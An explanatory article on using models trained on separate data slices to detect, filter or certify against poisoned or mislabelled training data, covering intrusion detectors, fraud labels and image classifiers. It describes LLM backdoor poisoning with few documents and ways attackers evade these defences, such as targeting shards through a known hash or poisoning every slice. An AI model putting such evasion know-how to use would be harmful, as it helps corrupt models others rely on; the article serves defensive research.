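# Models trained on different slices of data as monitors of one another

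## How disagreement between models can serve as an alarm

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from a training set of examples. When some of the examples are bad, the people training the model often have no easy way to find out, because the set may hold millions of items and the finished model has no record of which behaviour came from which item. One proposed remedy is to train several models, each on a different part of the training set, and compare their answers. A flaw in one part should affect only the models trained on that part. The other models should answer differently, and the difference gives an operator somewhere to start looking.

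An early example comes from network intrusion detectors, which learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag whatever does not fit. Suppose a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through the network for one afternoon while the training traffic was being recorded. A detector trained on the whole recording will treat the worm's packets as ordinary and miss the next outbreak. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) addresses this by cutting the recording into short stretches of time and training a separate detector on each. The detector trained on the afternoon of the outbreak accepts the worm, but those trained on worm-free stretches reject it, and their votes mark the packets for removal. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), credits this work as the first such cleaning procedure for unlabelled data.

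A slice is a part of the training set used to train one model, called a sub-model. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam and not spam. An ensemble is a set of classifiers whose answers are combined, usually by voting. Engineers normally build ensembles because the combined answer tends to be more accurate than a single model's. Monitoring focuses on the inputs where the classifiers disagree.

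### Flaws that might show up as disagreement

Some flaws are deliberate. In a poisoning attack, someone adds, removes or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. The attack can create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, the attacker might put a small patch on some training photographs and give them a wrong label. The trained model then gives that label to any picture with the patch but still labels other pictures correctly. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor because the test pictures don't contain the patch.

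An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

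Backdoors are one kind of hidden behaviour, which ordinary testing misses because it appears only under narrow conditions. A model may also learn such behaviour by accident from a small part of its data. Monitoring by comparing sub-models does not require knowing whether someone planted the behaviour maliciously.

Disagreement may also flag out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or population than the training data. For example, a classifier trained only on digits must label a picture of a letter as a digit, and it may do so with high confidence. There is less reason to expect disagreement here than with poisoned data, because letters are missing from every slice. But sub-models trained without letters may still give different answers.

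### Dividing the data

The way the data is divided determines which flaws stay confined. Shards are slices that share no examples. Designers usually assign examples to shards at random or with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, which determines its shard. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used the sum of an image's pixel values as the hash. Because an image's shard depends only on that image, adding or removing one training image changes one shard and therefore one sub-model. The older technique of bagging lacks this property because each model trains on its own random sample of the whole set. These samples overlap, so a single bad example can reach many models.

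Splitting training data at random dilutes a poisoning attack. If an attacker puts 250 poisoned documents into a training set and the developer then splits it at random into ten shards, each shard receives about 25, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Those experiments did not involve shards, but they found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their proportion, so the dilution should help. An attacker would need perhaps ten times as many documents to poison all ten sub-models. One who knows the hash rule that assigns documents to shards could use fewer by writing documents that all land in a few chosen shards.

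Skewed slices differ systematically, with one slice per month, website, contractor or subject, so a flaw with a single origin stays in one slice. If the data is split by website, all 250 documents from a compromised website go into the same slice, so they probably ruin one sub-model and leave the other nine clean. However, sub-models trained on different subjects can also disagree for many reasons that have nothing to do with a flaw.

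A designer can also train each sub-model on everything except one part of the data, leaving out a different source or class each time. Each sub-model is strong because it lacks only a little of the data. But a flaw in one source now reaches every sub-model except the one trained without that source. With ten sources, nine sub-models carry the flaw, so the majority vote gives the wrong answer and the only warning is the disagreement of the remaining sub-model.

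### Measuring disagreement

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to count votes. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) studied a detector of malicious PDF files made of about a thousand small classifiers called decision trees, each built from a random subset of the data. They computed an agreement score, A = 2 × |*v* − 0.5|, where *v* is the share of trees voting "malicious". The score is 1 when all the trees give the same answer and 0 when they split evenly.

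Counting votes ignores how confident each sub-model was. Most classifiers put a probability on every class, so one can measure the distance between these probability distributions instead. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) defines disagreement as

Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄),

where pₘ is the distribution from sub-model *m*, p̄ is the average over all sub-models, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

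Suppose one sub-model puts 100% on class A and another puts 100% on class B. Their average is 50:50, and each sub-model is one bit away from it, so the total disagreement is two bits. If both sub-models instead predict 50:50, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. A common alternative score, the entropy of the averaged prediction, measures only how spread out the average is, so it is one bit in both cases. It therefore can't distinguish sub-models that contradict each other from sub-models that are all unsure, as they might be about a blurred photograph. A monitor built from models trained on different slices of data should measure contradiction, so it needs a score that separates the two cases. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) addresses the same problem by averaging the distance between pairs of sub-models.

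Researchers can also compare what happens inside the sub-models. A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called its activations. Two sub-models can give the same answer with quite different activations, so comparing them might reveal a difference that has not affected the output. However, separately trained networks do not arrange their internal units in the same order, so the fortieth number in one list may not correspond to the fortieth in another. The comparison is easier when every sub-model began as a copy of the same pretrained network, known as the base model.

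### Outvoting, alarm and proof

An ensemble can protect against a flaw without anyone learning that the flaw exists. If two of ten sub-models are bad, the other eight outvote them and the ensemble still gives the right answer. An alarm alerts the operator that this input, or the data behind it, needs attention, but it doesn't provide a better answer.

Smutz and Stavrou used disagreement among the decision trees in an ensemble to catch malicious documents that a majority vote would miss. An ordinary ensemble classifies a document as malicious when more than half of the trees do. Theirs gave a classification only when at least 75% of the trees agreed, and otherwise returned "uncertain". On about 100,000 documents from a working network, it marked about 1.6% of the harmless ones as uncertain. They then tested 100 malicious files disguised by an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. A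 majority vote would have passed 95 of them as harmless, but only 33 passed under the 75% rule. The rule was much less effective against another attack, which hid a complete malicious PDF in a compressed part of a harmless one, where the detector did not look. Of 100 such files, 93 were classified as harmless rather than uncertain, because disagreement doesn't help when every tree misses the same evidence.

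The flagged documents were also useful as training data. Smutz and Stavrou took a separate batch of 10,000 documents, picked out the 200 for which more than a quarter of the votes were "malicious", and added them with correct labels to the training set. The number of harmless documents in the uncertain band fell from 1,611 to 209. Adding all 10,000 reduced it to 182, so the 200 flagged documents provided most of the benefit.

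A vote among sub-models can also provide a proof, which is stronger than a repair or a warning. Suppose ten sub-models trained on separate shards all give the same answer. Adding or removing any four training examples can change at most four votes, so the answer still wins by at least six to four. This kind of guarantee is called a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on how many training examples must change before the prediction can change. It holds whether or not anyone attacked the data, but it does not establish that the prediction is correct.

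*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) shows when disagreement alone implies that at least one classifier falls short of a required standard, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose two classifiers label 100 items, each truly A or B, and the standard is to be right on more than half of the As and more than half of the Bs. One classifier answers A 90 times and the other answers A 10 times. The first gave only ten B answers, so it can meet the standard only if there are fewer than 20 true Bs. The second gave only ten A answers, so it can meet the standard only if there are fewer than 20 true As. Both conditions cannot hold with 100 items, so at least one classifier falls short of the standard.

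*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the method to language models that grade other models, again with no false positives. The method can work with little data. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), disagreements over 25 comparisons were enough to show that two graders could not both be more than 46% accurate on each of three possible verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues liken the alarm to a smoke detector, which does not locate the fire or put it out. The absence of an alarm also does not show that the classifiers are accurate, because if they all fail in the same way, their answers match and there is no contradiction to detect.

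### A worked example with ten sub-models

Suppose ten sub-models choose between two answers, and each is wrong on 10% of ordinary inputs, independently of the others. Independence is a generous assumption. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten language-model judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, though those judges were not trained on separate slices of data.

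All ten sub-models are right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An alarm that responds to any dissent would flag about 65% of clean inputs, and people would soon switch it off. Requiring more dissenters, meaning sub-models on the losing side of the vote, quickly lowers the false-alarm rate, but the alarm then misses more attacks. In the table, "captured" sub-models are those that poison has caused to give the attacker's answer. The last column is calculated as if all the others answer correctly.

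| Dissenters required | Clean inputs flagged | Captured sub-models that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1 to 9 |
| 2 | 26% | 2 to 8 |
| 3 | 7% | 3 to 7 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 4 to 6 |
| 5 | 0.15% | 5 only |

With ten sub-models, suppose the alarm goes off when at least four disagree with the most common answer. If poisoned data corrupts two sub-models, the other eight outvote them and the user gets the right answer, but no alarm goes off and the poison stays in the training set. If it corrupts five, the vote ties and the alarm goes off. If it corrupts eight, the attacker's answer wins, and the two unaffected sub-models are too few to trigger the alarm. The first and last cases both produce a vote of eight to two, so the count alone can't show which side is poisoned.

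The same kind of trade-off appears with real data. *Unsupervised Cross-Protocol Anomaly Analysis in Mobile Core Networks via Multi-Embedding Models Consensus* (2026) describes six anomaly detectors that share the same training data but represent each record differently. When four detectors had to agree that a record was anomalous, 7.7% of records were flagged. When five had to agree, 3.9% were.

### What the alarm needs

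The example shows that the flaw has to be absent from enough slices. Cretu and colleagues wrote this requirement for their traffic detectors as 1 − V > Nₚ, where V is the largest share of "abnormal" votes a packet can receive and still pass as normal, and Nₚ is the largest share of sub-models that any one attack poisons. If V is 0.35, the method can tolerate an attack that poisons less than 65% of the sub-models. This requirement is less strict than the two-sided count in the table because "abnormal" votes serve as a warning even when they are in the minority.

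Sub-models also have to agree on ordinary inputs. If each of the ten sub-models errs on only 2% of inputs, an alarm set at two dissenters flags about 1.6% of clean inputs and responds when anywhere from two to eight sub-models are captured. If each errs on 25%, even the four-dissenter alarm flags about 22% of clean inputs.

Some of this background disagreement would occur however the data was divided. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset and measured their disagreement rate, the share of new inputs on which the two gave different labels. This rate was close to the error rate of either classifier alone. When they trained pairs on the same data, changing only the random starting values or the order of the examples, the disagreement rate was only slightly lower. A monitor built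 from slices therefore has to distinguish the effect of a bad slice from the disagreement that training produces anyway. Measuring that disagreement requires only unlabelled inputs, which are easy to collect.

Splitting the data into more shards limits a given batch of poisoned examples to a smaller share of the sub-models, but it also gives each sub-model less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi found that the average sub-model was right 56% of the time with 50 shards and 23% with 1,000.

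## Network traffic models trained on three-hour slices

Splitting training data at random doesn't protect a model that can learn an attack from a single copy, even though it leaves fewer copies in each shard. Anagram, one of two intrusion detectors that Cretu and colleagues tested, stores the short byte sequences in its training data and treats them as normal. Suppose a worm sends 1,000 identical packets in one afternoon. If an operator splits the recording at random into 100 shards, each shard gets about ten of the packets, and all 100 detectors learn to accept the worm. If the operator instead cuts the recording into consecutive three-hour slices, only two or three slices contain the worm.

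Slicing by time works because most attacks are brief. Once a worm breaks out, administrators disconnect or repair the infected machines, and its packets become rare, while ordinary requests for web pages recur day after day. Cretu and colleagues therefore expected any particular attack to appear in only a few slices, except in cases such as a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, or the period when a fast worm like Slammer is still spreading.

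### From slices to a cleaned training set

The method needs only a detector that can learn from a batch of packets and then label a new packet normal or abnormal. Cretu and colleagues cut 300 hours of traffic into 100 three-hour slices and trained a detector, which they called a micro-model, on each. They then ran all 100 micro-models over the packets from the next 100 hours. The score of a packet P is the weighted share of micro-models that found it abnormal:

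SCORE(P) = (1/W) Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ

Here Lᵢ is 1 if micro-model *i* labels the packet abnormal and 0 if normal, wᵢ is that micro-model's weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Simple voting gives every micro-model the same weight. Weighted voting, which worked slightly better, weights each micro-model by the number of packets in its slice, so one trained on a busy afternoon counts for more than one trained in the middle of the night.

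Packets that score no more than a threshold V go into the cleaned training set. A new detector, the sanitized model, is trained on this set and then monitors the network. An "abnormal model" is trained on the packets that the vote rejected. The micro-models' disagreement is used only to clean the training data, so they never have to run on live traffic.

Suppose the weights are equal and V is 0.35. A worm that appears in six of the 100 slices scores 0.94, because the other 94 micro-models flag it as abnormal, and its packets are left out. A harmless request that 30 micro-models flag scores 0.30 and stays. A harmless form that students used for only one week might score 0.95 and be left out too. Cretu and colleagues accepted such losses, and even wanted to remove some harmless data, such as the random strings in web cookies, because it reveals little about normal traffic. But the sanitized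 model may raise a false alarm when similar traffic returns.

With V at 0.35, the condition 1 − V > Nₚ holds for an attack in up to 64 of the 100 slices. The condition assumes that every clean micro-model rejects the attack, so it is not a guarantee. If only half of them rejected it, an attack in 30 slices would score 0.35 and stay in the training set.

Long slices leave fewer micro-models to vote, and one attack can corrupt a larger share of them. Very short slices contain too little ordinary traffic, so the micro-models reject harmless packets. Three hours gave the best results of the lengths Cretu and colleagues tried.

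### Results on three university servers

The recording covered 500 hours and about four million packets. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), describes the three hosts, all in Columbia University's computer science department. The host www served the department's home page, www1 led to students' home pages, and lists ran the mailing lists. The researchers used the last 100 hours for testing. They also swapped the cleaning and test periods and averaged the results.

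They tried the method on two detectors. Anagram flags a packet when too many of its byte sequences are new. Payl records how often each byte value occurs in packets of a given length, and flags packets whose byte frequencies are far from the average for that length.

| Detector and host | Attacks detected, before → after cleaning | False-alarm rate, before → after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
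| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 76.76% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.19% → 86.54% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

Anagram detected no attacks when trained on uncleaned traffic, because that traffic contained the same attacks as the test. Giving it known-attack signatures from Snort, a rule-based intrusion detector, raised detection to only 17–20%. Cleaning the training data raised detection to 100% without any signatures.

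Payl improved less, since some attack packets had nearly the same mix of bytes as ordinary traffic, and cleaning the training data can't help a detector detect a difference it doesn't measure. The large fall in Payl's false alarms on lists came from packets of a single length, 161. The uncleaned model had learned a misleading average for that length, and the vote removed the packets that caused it.

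Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms. The www1 test contained about 775,000 packets, so Anagram's 0.10% rate means roughly 775 false alarms, compared with 99 attack packets, and Payl's 6.64% means about 51,000. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending flagged packets to a "shadow" server, a closely monitored copy of the real one that checks whether a packet is harmful. Their more thorough version took 44 times as long as the ordinary server to handle a request. The average request would therefore take about 4% longer with Anagram's false-alarm rate (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 44 = 1.043) and almost four times as long with Payl's.

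The 100% detection rates come from tests with little variety. The tests contained 99, 70 and 81 attack packets, all from four attacks on phpBB, a program for running web forums. Packets from the same attack resemble one another, so the results are closer to four successes than to 250. Cretu and colleagues also inserted several well-known worms, including CodeRed, into the traffic, and the detectors caught them all after cleaning. Each worm appeared in only a small fraction of the slices, as the method requires.

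They also chose V to give the best detection, which an operator couldn't do without knowing where the attacks are. Ciocarlie later found a way to set both the slice length and V without labels. Each slice ends when new byte sequences become rare, which took about two hours and twenty minutes on average. To choose V, the method uses only disputed packets, which are those that at least one micro-model rejects. It picks the V that maximizes p(V) − V, where p(V) is the share of disputed packets that a threshold of V would keep. This keeps most of the disputed packets while holding the threshold low. With these automatic settings, Anagram detected 92.92% of the attack packets on www1, with a false-alarm rate of 0.16%. It still detected all the attack packets on lists.

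### An attack in every slice

Cretu and colleagues tested an attack lasting more than a few hours by putting a packet from one of the forum attacks into every slice and into the traffic the micro-models were meant to clean. All the micro-models accepted the packet, so they did not disagree about it. With V at 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. The false-alarm rate hardly changed, so an operator watching only that rate would not have noticed the drop in detection.

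With equal weights and V at 0.35, an attacker who knew the settings would need to place a packet in only 65 of the 100 slices. This would take about eight days at one packet every three hours. The attacker would also have to send the packet during the period being cleaned.

However, the attack has to look the same each time. In another test, the researchers used CLET, a tool that disguises malicious code so that each copy looks different. They put 20 samples into each of the 100 slices and another 100 into the traffic to be cleaned. Although every micro-model had been trained on 20 CLET samples, each one rejected all 100 in the traffic, because on average 82% of their byte sequences were new to it. After cleaning, the detector performed as well as if the samples had never been there.

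### Comparing models across sites

Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites exchange their abnormal models rather than their models of normal traffic, because an attack tends to look similar everywhere while ordinary traffic differs from site to site. For example, a packet that appears all week at one site may be rare at another.

A site can use another site's abnormal model in two ways. The direct method deletes from the local sanitized model every byte sequence that also appears in the other site's abnormal model. The indirect method discards the training packets that resemble the other site's abnormal traffic and retrains the local model on the rest.

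The researchers poisoned each of the three hosts in turn with each of the four forum attacks, leaving the other two clean. Poisoning cut average detection to between 45% and 52%, and both methods restored it to 100%. The direct method took less than half a minute but raised the false-alarm rate, for example from 0.10% to 0.24% on www1 and from 0.27% to 0.71% on www. The rate rose because the method deleted harmless sequences that were rare on the other hosts. On www1 it removed about 65,000 of 1.16 million sequences, whereas the indirect method removed 231. The indirect method took 11 to 33 minutes and did not raise the false-alarm rate on any host.

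These tests assume that at least one other site has seen the attack and rejected it. An attacker who poisons all the sites in the same way would defeat the comparison, though that takes more work. The three hosts belonged to one department, and traffic at unrelated organisations might differ more, which would worsen the direct method's false alarms. A dishonest site could also cause false alarms by putting another site's ordinary traffic in its abnormal model. Cretu and colleagues left that problem open, and it also arises when participants in joint training check one another's updates.

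### Voting on wrong labels

Before micro-models, researchers had used votes to clean training data of a different fault, wrong labels. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999, Brodley and Friedl (2011) divided a labelled dataset into parts. For each part, they trained several kinds of classifier on the other parts and checked whether the classifiers' answers matched the given labels. A majority filter removes an example when more than half of the classifiers contradict its label, and a consensus filter removes it only when they all do. Filtering improved the final classifier's accuracy when up to 30% of the labels were wrong.

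The choice between the filters depends on whether it is worse to discard good examples or to keep bad ones. Suppose three classifiers make independent errors, and each has a 20% chance of contradicting a correct label and a 20% chance of accepting a wrong one. The majority filter discards 10.4% of the good examples and keeps 10.4% of the bad ones. The consensus filter discards only 0.8% of the good examples but keeps 48.8% of the bad ones. Brodley and Friedl recommended consensus when data is scarce and a majority when it is plentiful. With V at 0.35, Cretu and colleagues removed packets even more readily than a majority filter would, which suits network traffic because it is so plentiful.

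*FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) applied micro-models to fraud detection at Amazon Web Services. Evidence of fraud can arrive weeks after someone opens an account, so recent data contains fraudulent accounts still labelled legitimate. When a fraud model flags one of these accounts, the flag wrongly counts as a false alarm, and the company overestimates how many honest customers the model would affect.

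One remedy is to correct the labels using the fraud model's scores, by marking the highest-scoring "legitimate" accounts as fraud. But some of those accounts belong to honest customers, and relabelling them leaves the model's mistakes on them out of the count. Tittelfitz proved that, among methods that mark the right total number of accounts as fraud and make the same number of labelling errors, this one underestimates the false-alarm rate the most.

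Micro-models weaken the link between label errors and the errors of the model under test. Tittelfitz shuffled the training data, divided it into shards and trained a classifier on each. The classifiers voted on which labels in a separate validation set to change. Unlike time slices, shuffled shards all contain some of the late labels, so this version does not confine the flaw to a few models. This version depends on the classifiers making different mistakes.

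On a public dataset of card payments with artificially added label errors, Tittelfitz set the fraud model's true false-alarm rate to 1%. The estimated rate was 1.6% without cleaning, 0.5% when the model corrected the labels itself, and 1.0% with micro-models. On Amazon's own data, with the true rate again at 1%, the estimate was 2.9% without cleaning, almost zero with self-correction, and 0.2% with micro-models. A company relying on the micro-model estimate would wrongly flag about five times as many customers as it expected. The micro-models probably shared some of the fraud model's mistakes, since they learned from the same kind of data with the same late labels. Tittelfitz did not test whether slicing by time would have helped.

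### Contaminated training data in 2026

Some anomaly detectors are far more vulnerable than others to contaminated training data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector catches more attacks and falls as it raises more false alarms. When they added attack records equal to 1% of the normal training data, the score of local outlier factor, a detector that compares each new record with its nearest neighbours in the training data, fell from 0.876 to 0.398. A few attack records in that data can make similar attacks look normal. Four simpler detectors lost at most 0.068 in any test, even with 10% added, but they had started lower, between 0.73 and 0.81. An operator who suspects contamination might therefore choose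 a detector that scores lower on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds with clean, labelled data, which many operators lack.

Other methods change how the detector learns. Some give suspicious examples less weight, while others use them to train the detector to recognize anomalies. *RoCA* (2025) takes the second approach for time series. *IMPACT* (2026) also takes it, estimating how each training example influences the model and relabeling the likely contaminants as anomalies. On some datasets, IMPACT performed better as contamination increased because it had more anomalies to learn from. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) adds a very small set of known anomalies to the training data.

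Cleaning the data before training is still common, but it doesn't require many models. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) trains a single autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then tries to reconstruct it. It removes examples whose reconstruction quality fluctuates unusually over the first ten rounds of training. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, cleaning improved F1 by 11.2% on average. The method can be used without knowing how much of the data is contaminated, but it removes some examples even from clean data and works poorly when contamination is heavy.

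Some recent methods still compare models trained on different parts of the data. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2023) trains models on partly overlapping subsets and, for each example, compares the models that trained on it with those that did not. In *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the method most similar to micro-models to look for defects in photographs of industrial products. They divide the photographs at random into five shards, train a sub-model on each and average the five anomaly scores for every photograph. They then train the final detector on the 40% of photographs with the lowest average scores.

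When 10% of the training photographs showed defects, the final detector ranked a random photograph with a defect above a random one without 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the best rival. The lead was larger on clean training data, 93.4% to 91.4%, so this comparison doesn't show how much the filtering contributed. Random shards can work here because defects vary, and a sub-model trained on a scratch may still flag a dent. If a faulty machine left the same mark on every tenth product, that mark would appear in all five shards, and the sub-models might all learn to treat it as normal.

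## Image classifiers trained on separate shards

Random shards can provide a certificate of how many changes to the training data an answer can withstand, even when they can't reveal a flaw. Levine and Feizi designed Deep Partition Aggregation for this purpose.

An image's hash is the sum of its pixel values. The remainder after dividing the hash by the number of shards determines which shard the image goes into. With 50 shards, an image whose pixel values add up to 312,407 goes into shard 7. All the sub-models classify every new image, and the most common answer becomes the final classification.

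The hash must depend only on the image itself. Suppose the operator instead assigned images by their position in a list, with the first going to shard 1, the second to shard 2 and so on. An attacker who inserted one image at the top would move every other image to the next shard and change all 50 sub-models. A rule that depended on the total number of images would have the same weakness.

Training must also be deterministic, so that the same shard always produces the same sub-model. Neural networks usually start from random values and read their examples in random order, so two training runs on one shard can give different answers to the same picture. Adding an image to shard 7 and retraining could then change the votes of the other 49 sub-models by chance. To prevent this, Levine and Feizi fixed the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, and sorted the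 images within each shard. Each shard has its own seed, which makes the sub-models' answers less alike. They also had to correct the training code they borrowed, which rescaled images using constants calculated from the whole training set, so one bad image could have affected every sub-model.

### How the certificate works

Suppose the ensemble labels a picture "cat", and an attacker can add or remove a total of *r* training images. Each change affects only one shard, and so only the sub-model trained on it, which means at most *r* votes can change. At worst, a change turns a vote for cat into a vote for a rival, say dog, and cuts cat's lead over dog by two. So *r* changes can cut cat's lead by at most 2*r*.

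The proof also has to deal with ties. The classes are numbered, and when two of them tie, the lower number wins. In CIFAR-10, bird comes before cat and cat before dog, so cat wins a tie with dog but loses one with bird. To allow for this, add one vote to the count of every rival with a lower number than the winner. If *a* is the winner's count and *b* is the highest count among the rivals after this adjustment, the certificate is

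⌊(*a* − *b*) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

With 50 shards, suppose 35 sub-models vote for cat, 10 for dog and five for other classes. Cat leads dog by 25 votes, and half of 25 is 12.5, so the certificate is 12 insertions or deletions. After 12 changes the count could be 23 to 22, and a thirteenth could make it 22 to 23. If the original count were 34 to 10, the certificate would still be 12, because the worst outcome is a 22–22 tie, which cat wins. If dog led cat by 34 to 10, the certificate would be only 11, because 12 changes could produce the same tie and cat would win.

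Thirteen changes might not be enough in practice, since one bad image may not alter a sub-model's vote. But the proof holds even against an attacker who knows the hash function and aims every image at a sub-model that votes for cat.

An operator usually has only the current training set, which may already be poisoned. The proof still applies because it covers any two training sets that differ by at most 12 images. If an attacker has added 12 images or fewer, an ensemble trained without them would also have answered "cat".

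Altering an image counts as two changes because it removes the original and adds a new version. The new version has different pixels and may land in a different shard, so two votes can change. A certificate of 12 therefore covers only six altered images. A wrong label counts as one change, because Levine and Feizi's hash ignores labels and the relabelled image stays in its shard. The same certificate therefore covers 12 wrong labels.

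### The cost of small shards

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). In the table, the median certificate is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Average sub-model accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
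|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that the combined vote of sub-models trained on 20 images each can still be correct, even though the sub-models are wrong half the time. The certificate of 509 images is 0.85% of the MNIST training set. On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate is nine images, less than 0.02% of the training set. With 1,000 shards, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images, so there is no median to report.

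The certificate cannot exceed half the number of shards, so protection against larger attacks requires more shards. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. Against 10 changes, 50 shards certified 46.4% of images as correct and 250 shards certified 44.3%. Against 20 changes, the figures were 19.4% and 34.0%. Fewer, larger shards are therefore better for an operator who expects only a few bad images.

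The loss of accuracy is severe on harder tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) reports results on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network trained on all the data was right 52.5% of the time. The vote was right 35.9% of the time with three shards and 18.3% with 16, even though 16 shards can certify at most eight changes. Wang and Feizi also made the sub-models smaller to save computation, but that explains little of the loss. A single network of the size they used with four shards scored 50.7% when trained on all the data, while the four-shard vote scored 32.1%.

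Results can be much better if only the labels are suspect. In a second version of the method, every sub-model learns general visual features from all the images without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own shard. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate and the median certificate was 392 wrong labels. The extreme case is telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The unlabelled images fall into two clusters, so Levine and Feizi could put a single labelled image in each shard and decide by majority vote which cluster was which. Accuracy was 95.5%, and it stayed there for any set of up to 5,952 wrong labels out of 13,007. This version does not protect against an attacker who can insert images, for example by posting them on a website from which a developer collects data.

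### Stronger certificates from the same data

The basic certificate assumes that every bad image takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. Finite Aggregation, which Wang and colleagues introduced, weakens this assumption. It splits the data into many small buckets and copies each bucket into several training sets, so each image reaches several sub-models. Applied to a 50-shard design with 16 copies of each bucket, it produces 800 sub-models. Each sub-model still trains on about a fiftieth of the data, and each image still reaches a fiftieth of the sub-models.

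Suppose 560 of the 800 sub-models vote for cat, 160 for dog and 80 for something else, the same proportions as 35, 10 and five. Cat leads dog by 400. At worst, a bad image reaches 16 sub-models that all vote for cat, and switching them to dog cuts the lead by 32. If every bad image could do this, 13 would overturn the result, as before. But many groups of 16 include sub-models that already vote for dog, and the attacker gains nothing by reaching those. If every group had the same mix as the whole ensemble, each bad image would cut the lead by only 24, and the certificate would rise from 12 bad images to 16.

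Real groups differ, and the attacker can pick the most useful ones, so the gains are smaller. With 32 copies on CIFAR-10, the certificate rose for 38% of test images, by an average of 1.2. Across the experiments, Finite Aggregation raised the share of images certified as correct by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, but using 32 copies requires training 32 times as many sub-models.

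Another improvement, which takes less computation, is to change how the sub-models vote. In the basic method, the five that voted for neither cat nor dog don't affect the gap between those two classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two leading classes, in which each sub-model votes for whichever it scored higher. If all five scored cat higher, the second round is 40 to 10, and an attacker needs at least 16 changes to make dog win, up from 13. If all five scored dog higher, it is 35 to 15, and 11 changes could be enough.

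The second round also gives an attacker new routes, such as lifting two other classes above cat in the first round so that cat never reaches the second, or lifting a third class past dog so that it faces cat instead. The certificate has to allow for whichever route needs the least poisoning. Even so, compared with an ordinary vote among the same sub-models, the run-off raised the share of certified images by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on traffic signs. It needs no extra training but slightly lowers accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, training took about three hours, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with 16 copies.

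Rezaei and colleagues got larger gains by training several networks on each shard and averaging their scores. This doesn't weaken the proof, because a bad image still affects only the networks trained on its shard. With 50 shards on CIFAR-10 and an attack making 20 changes to the training data, Finite Aggregation certified 19.9% of images. The run-off with averaged networks certified 27.5% with 16 networks per shard and 47.6% with 32. Most of the improvement came from the averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10.

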